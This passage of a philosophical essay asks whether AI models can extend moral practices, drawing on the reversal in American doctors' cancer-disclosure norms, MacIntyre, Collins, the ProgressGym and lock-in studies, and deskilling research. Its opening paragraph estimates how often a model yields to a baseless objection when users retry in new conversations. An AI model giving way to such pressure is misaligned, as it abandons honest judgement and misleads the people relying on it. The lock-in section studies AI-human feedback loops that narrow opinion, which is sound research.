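Pressure also works differently on a model, because a user can start again in a new conversation. A doctor would remember the daughter's earlier attempts and want to know why she kept asking. Suppose a model yields to a baseless objection one time in four, and each attempt is independent. A user who opens five new conversations then has a 76 per cent chance of getting the answer they want at least once (1 − 0.75⁵). Real attempts on the same case are probably less independent, so the true figure may be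 lower.

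## Extending a practice

A junior doctor who takes correction well ends up acting like the best of his seniors. At a Chicago hospital in 1961, that would usually have meant keeping a cancer diagnosis from the patient. Other doctors later decided that such seniors were wrong, and an account of ethical know-how should allow for such judgments.

Applying a standard to a new case differs from changing the standard. A doctor who believes in telling patients the truth has to work out what to do when test results reach a patient's phone before she has seen them herself, but she can still apply the standard she already has. A doctor in 1961 who decided that patients were entitled to hear their diagnosis was rejecting the standard his colleagues applied.

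People also change standards for different kinds of reason. A hospital might order its doctors to tell patients their diagnoses because lawsuits had become expensive, which has nothing to do with what medicine is for. A doctor might instead argue that withholding diagnoses conflicts with medicine's own aim of serving patients' good, because patients who don't know what is wrong with them can't choose between treatments.

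### MacIntyre's definition of a practice

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known account of this kind of change in *After Virtue* (1981). He defines a practice as a complex, socially established, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people achieve *internal goods*, which they can get only by taking part. Chess, farming, medicine and portrait painting are practices, but noughts and crosses is too simple to be one.

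MacIntyre imagines a child who plays chess only because an adult has promised him sweets, with more if he wins. The child has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. If he comes to care about the skill and imagination that chess demands, he has no reason to cheat, because cheating can't give him those. The sweets are an *external* good, and he could have got them another way.

MacIntyre ends his definition by saying that when people try to meet a practice's standards, their abilities and their ideas of its ends and goods "are systematically extended". Newcomers have to accept the existing standards and be judged by them, but may later have grounds to criticise those standards. He describes a living tradition as an argument carried on over generations, partly about what its goods are.

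If MacIntyre is right, a set of examples records judgements made under one version of a practice's standards. In that record, the first people to depart from that version for good reasons will look much like people making mistakes. MacIntyre offers no test for identifying them at the time, and he thinks practices can decay as well as improve.

### What the doctors of 1961 could have taught a model

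Doctors' views on telling cancer patients their diagnosis went through such a change. In Oken's survey of 219 doctors, 90 per cent were against telling. *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (Novack, Plumer and colleagues, 1979) reported 97 per cent in favour, based on 264 replies to a questionnaire given to 699 medical staff.

Doctors who favoured openness may have been more willing to reply. But even if all 435 who didn't reply had preferred silence, about 37 per cent of the staff would still have preferred telling, nearly four times the share in 1961. Sisk, Frankel and colleagues note in *The Truth about Truth-Telling in American Medicine* that the older policy of intentionally withholding information was the accepted norm for most of American history.

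Suppose engineers had trained a model on the answers Oken collected, treating each one as a verdict on a typical patient. About 197 verdicts would be "do not tell" and 22 would be "tell". The model's average loss on these verdicts is lowest, at about 0.33, when it gives "do not tell" a probability of 0.9. A model that matched the later doctors' opinions would give it a probability of 0.03, and its average loss on the 1961 verdicts would be about 3.2, roughly ten times as high. Because training reduces the loss, the finished model would have followed the 1961 standard and recommended not telling the patient.

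Very little in those examples pointed to the change. The 22 dissenting verdicts show that some doctors did things differently, but not why they did or that the others would come to agree with them. The trend didn't point to the change either. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients in Saudi Arabia* (Aljubran, 2010) reviews earlier American surveys in which the share of doctors who said they always told patients fell from 31 per cent in 1953 to 16 per cent in 1960. These surveys covered different doctors, so the fall may not be real, but a straight line through the two figures reaches zero in about 1967.

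Experience also misled some of the doctors. According to CancerNetwork, Oken's respondents said that experience was their main reason for preferring not to tell patients their diagnosis. CancerNetwork also recounts another doctor's story of a patient who seemed well until he learned his diagnosis, then declined rapidly and died. Yet in 1977 Novack and colleagues found that clinical experience was again the main influence, this time in favor of telling patients. A doctor who never tells has few chances to see how patients cope after being told well, so each policy may have produced the experience that seemed to confirm it. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still relying on emotional conviction instead of properly designed studies.

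Better evidence was available from people whose verdicts would not have been in the model's training data. When pollsters asked the American public whether doctors should tell patients they have cancer, 63 per cent said yes in 1948, 64 per cent in 1955 and 60 per cent in 1962. These figures are far above the one in ten among doctors, although Aljubran describes the two groups' attitudes as not so different. *Talking to patients about cancer* reports that later studies often found that over 90 per cent of cancer patients wanted to know.

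Aljubran attributes the reversal to several causes. The Nuremberg trials exposed experiments on people who had not consented, and social movements in the 1950s and 1960s demanded rights for women, consumers and eventually patients. Doctors could also treat more cancers, and they increasingly recognised that patients who understood their illness cooperated better. *The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?* warns that the causes are notoriously hard to identify. Some clearly came from outside medicine, but better treatment also gave patients real choices, and a doctor can hardly offer a choice between surgery and radiation without naming the disease.

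Doctors in both surveys could have said they were acting for the patient's good. By 1977 many more seem to have counted the patient's knowing and deciding as part of that good. This fits MacIntyre's description fairly well, because the doctors kept the aim but came to understand it differently.

### Why Collins thinks a machine would have to take part

Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge suggests why a machine might be unable to make such changes, or even keep up with them. Communities set standards, such as how far a baker's loaf may depart from the ideal, and keep changing them, often without announcing it. Someone who emigrates and returns thirty years later may still speak the language perfectly but get the jokes and manners wrong. People therefore stay competent by continuing to take part, much as Piore thinks factory workers do. According to Lowney, Collins said in 2018 that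 a machine would have to pass a demanding version of the Turing test to match this ability, showing common sense about the whole range of human life in conversation.

He has since applied the argument to language models. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge* (2024), Collins concedes that they could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet, but denies that this amounts to socialisation. Children acquire the basis of their moral understanding by growing up among other people, whereas companies try to align a model with accepted ethics after it has learned language. Collins allows that machines might one day acquire something equivalent to an upbringing, but worries that until then they could socialise us.

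The argument gives good reason to think that a machine must be connected in some way to the people whose standards are changing, but it doesn't show that the machine needs the same kind of connection that people have. Defenders of machine learning can point out that models are trained on past disputes, are regularly retrained, and talk with millions of users.

### Learning how people disputed their standards

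A language model learns from arguments as well as verdicts, and the arguments for telling patients they had cancer existed before doctors accepted them. *Time* reported that Charles Lund, a Boston cancer specialist, thought avoiding the truth might be as bad as stating it bluntly. In the 1950s, the surgeon Harold Sage asked on WNYC's *The Approach to the Cancer Patient and His Family* whether the truth was necessary. Sage thought that doctors had a duty to protect patients from hearing what was probably a death sentence, and that whether to tell a patient depended on the patient's personality, education, age and faith.

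A model trained on everything in print in 1961 could therefore have written a decent case for disclosure, which a classifier trained on Oken's answers could not. Official principles would have been little help. Saint Joseph's University's *Truth-Telling in Medicine* notes that the American Medical Association's professional code did not mention dealing honestly with patients until 1980, by which time most doctors had probably changed their minds.

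But the model would also have had to recognise that the minority had the better argument. It might have learned from history that people tend to abandon standards that ignore the wishes of those they affect, which favours disclosure. It might equally have learned that people who attack an old professional custom often turn out to be naive. Both patterns fit plenty of cases, so past disputes, like other examples, leave the choice open. This reply still seems the most promising of the three, and researchers could test it by training a model only on text from before a moral change and asking it which standards of the time looked weakest.

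In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built something close to this. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and made two models for each century, to stand in for the people of that time. They used a questionnaire to reduce each model's values to 19 numbers. They then compared two ways of training an AI system on preferences that shift from century to century. One trains on the current preferences, and the other extends the trend and trains on the predicted preferences.

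The simpler form of extrapolation did consistently worse than either following or a more elaborate form. On the task that rewarded closeness to later values, the best system that only followed scored 31.7, and the best system that extrapolated scored 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models reflect historical values only to a limited extent. All 18 models began as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, so even the thirteenth-century model had been trained on text about the abolition of slavery.

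The scoring also counts a system as making progress when it comes closer to what later centuries believed. Qiu and colleagues chose this standard to avoid deciding for themselves which direction is better. But a system that rejected a later century's mistake would lose marks.

### Retraining and the loop it creates

Retraining could have kept a model close to the majority. Suppose the share of doctors who preferred telling had risen steadily from 10 per cent in 1961 to 97 per cent in 1977, or about 5.4 points a year. The share would have passed half in 1968, and a model retrained every year to give the majority view would have switched a few months later.

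This assumes that the doctors ignore the model. Suppose instead that half of them do whatever it recommends, while the others change their minds as before. Even when 97 per cent of the independent half prefer telling, that is only 48.5 per cent of all doctors, so neither the majority view nor the model ever changes. If two in five doctors follow the model, it switches, but not until 1974. Engineers could avoid the delay by training only on doctors who had not consulted the model, but they would have to know which doctors those were.

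In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a loop of this kind. They define *lock-in* as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives shrink or vanish. Their mathematical model has one AI system and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, which the AI forms from the users' estimates. The users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence twice, and the AI then learns from the resulting estimates.

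Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI. A belief that travels from the users to the AI and back returns with its weight multiplied by

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and the group converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the group is certain to settle on a false value. At 0.9, an echo shrinks to about 0.5 per cent of its original weight after 50 round trips. At 1.1, it grows about 117-fold, so errors in the earliest measurements overwhelm all later evidence. With 100 users, the number exceeds 1 whenever both weights are above 0.1.

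Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows, and that checking facts independently has an opposing effect. The result also concerns a measurable quantity, and nobody can measure whether a patient ought to know. But the double counting can happen without a measurable quantity. A doctor may take a program's agreement as confirmation, although the program learned its answer from doctors like her.

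The researchers also ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI model played 100 people with opinions taken from an internet debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had summarised their views. On all four subjects, opinions started well spread out and ended up bunched near one end of the scale. Because the researchers had told the simulated people to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, the simulation shows only what such a feedback loop could do.

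Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that real users had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If new versions trained on users' data feed people's ideas back to them, variety should begin to fall faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, it did after all three updates they could examine.

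Other results were less clear. Over the whole period, variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The measures record which ideas people bring up, and people may bring up fewer ideas while disagreeing about them as much as ever. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. The study gives reason to worry about the loop but doesn't establish that it has narrowed anyone's moral views.

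Retraining also requires a decision about whose judgements to use. In a 2008 survey that Aljubran cites, 56 per cent of doctors in Saudi Arabia would tell a patient about an incurable cancer even if the family objected, and 49 per cent of hospital visitors agreed. Yet in a small study at one Saudi teaching hospital, 113 of 114 cancer patients wanted to know everything. A developer would get different advice from a model depending on which group's judgements were used to train it.

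Aljubran recommends an approach that the American doctors Hallenbeck and Arnold proposed. The family may hear the news first, but the doctor tells them that he must answer truthfully if the patient asks. The patient may then leave the decisions to a relative. This respects the family's role without denying the patient's right to know. A model trained only to choose between "tell" and "do not tell" could not have produced this approach. A language model could, because it isn't restricted to two labels, but retraining it on the majority's verdicts would not lead it to do so.

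### Conversations with millions of people

Language models now talk with far more people than any doctor does, and these conversations look more like taking part in a practice. A user can tell a model that its advice ignores what patients want, and the model can reply, ask what she means and revise its answer. Some of what she says may also be new to the model.

If a doctor persuades a colleague over lunch, the colleague may act differently the next day and persuade somebody else. But if a thousand doctors each made the same good objection to a model, the next doctor would still have to start again unless developers trained on the conversations. Training turns the objection into one more example, and the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe runs through this kind of data. Whether an unpopular but sound objection has any effect then depends on how the developer selects and weighs it.

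A member of a practice also has something to lose. Colleagues who think a doctor's new policy is cruel can refuse to refer patients to her, and she may have to defend it for years before they accept it. Her willingness to do so gives them a reason to take the policy seriously. A model can defend any policy without risking anything. That doesn't make its arguments worse, and a reformer in 1961 might have welcomed its help in writing hers. But she would then be the one extending the practice, using the model as she might use a good library.

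### New moves and new proofs

Machines have produced things their teachers had never thought of. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professionals at first took for a mistake, and human players have since changed their style by studying such programs. Chuma and colleagues describe a more recent case from mathematics, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions that was found with the AI model Fable. Mathematicians learned of the counterexample in July 2026, and anyone competent can verify it with a short calculation.

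These results refute the claim that a system trained on examples can only repeat them. They don't settle whether a machine can extend a practice in MacIntyre's sense, because the standard of success stayed fixed throughout. AlphaGo's move was good because it helped to win under the existing rules of Go, and a counterexample is correct if the calculation works. Nobody had to argue for a different understanding of winning or proving, as the reformers had to argue for a different understanding of a patient's good. Chuma and colleagues make this point about a training loop with an exact test, which they say evolves within its test but not across it.

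Mathematics also has standards that no program checks, such as which problems are worth working on and whether a proof explains anything. Chuma and colleagues report that the mathematician Terence Tao is concerned about these standards. A solved problem normally leads to talks, workshops and new collaborations, but Tao has observed that results found with AI often come from people who can't answer questions about them, and that these results lead to less of this activity. This is one distinguished mathematician's impression, not a systematic count. Tao himself wrote an explanation of the Jacobian counterexample to understand it better, so mathematicians can still work with such results, as Go players did with AlphaGo's moves.

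### The people who would have to extend it

If people must extend a practice themselves, it matters whether they keep the ability to do so. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue that AI threatens this ability even when its decisions are good. They start from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues through practice. People become generous by repeatedly deciding how much to give, to whom and when. Managers get similar practice by deciding whom to hire, and bank officers by deciding who should get a loan. If programs take over these decisions, people get less practice, and Eisikovits and Feldman expect the loss to spread to private life.

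Eisikovits and Feldman's main illustration is a case decided by Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. A man who had lost his job panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer gave him 11 months, less than the legal minimum, and let him go out to work during the day. He served his sentence and found a new job, but the prosecution appealed and a higher court ordered the minimum sentence. Forer imposed it and then resigned. Eisikovits and Feldman compare the sentencing rules to an algorithm, since both replace a person's judgement.

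Forer's judgement was still sound, however, and she left because the court would not let her use it. Her story therefore shows frustration more than lost skill. It may be better evidence about how practices change. The sentence she imposed departed from the rule, and other judges could examine her reason and the result. If a program set every sentence, there would be no such departures, and people who wanted to reform the rule would have fewer cases to support their arguments.

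Some early evidence suggests that skills fade. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which experienced doctors, after a few months of routinely using AI in colonoscopies, found fewer precancerous growths when working without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers who learned a new software library with AI understood it less well than those who learned it without AI. Neither study concerned moral judgement. Spotting a growth is a narrow perceptual skill, and a doctor who stops practising it may still argue well about what patients are owed.

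The obvious objection is that fairer decisions matter more than the skills of the people who used to make them. A defendant whom judges have treated unfairly has little reason to care whether judges get enough practice. Eisikovits and Feldman accept that algorithms may well be fairer, but answer that people also value being able to judge for themselves. That answer is weak when the decision affects someone other than the person judging. They could add that future defendants will also need someone who can notice when the program's standard of fairness has become outdated.

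They also consider the suggestion that people freed from routine decisions could practise judgement in family life and hobbies, but call this a hypothetical benefit set against a present loss. Family life offers plenty of practice in kindness and tact, but much less in deciding whether to tell a stranger that he is dying. Doctors learn that mainly at work. Novack and colleagues' respondents emphasised medical school and hospital training as influences on their policy more than Oken's had. Older doctors had apparently taught the new standard to their students, which they could do because the students still had to decide what to say.
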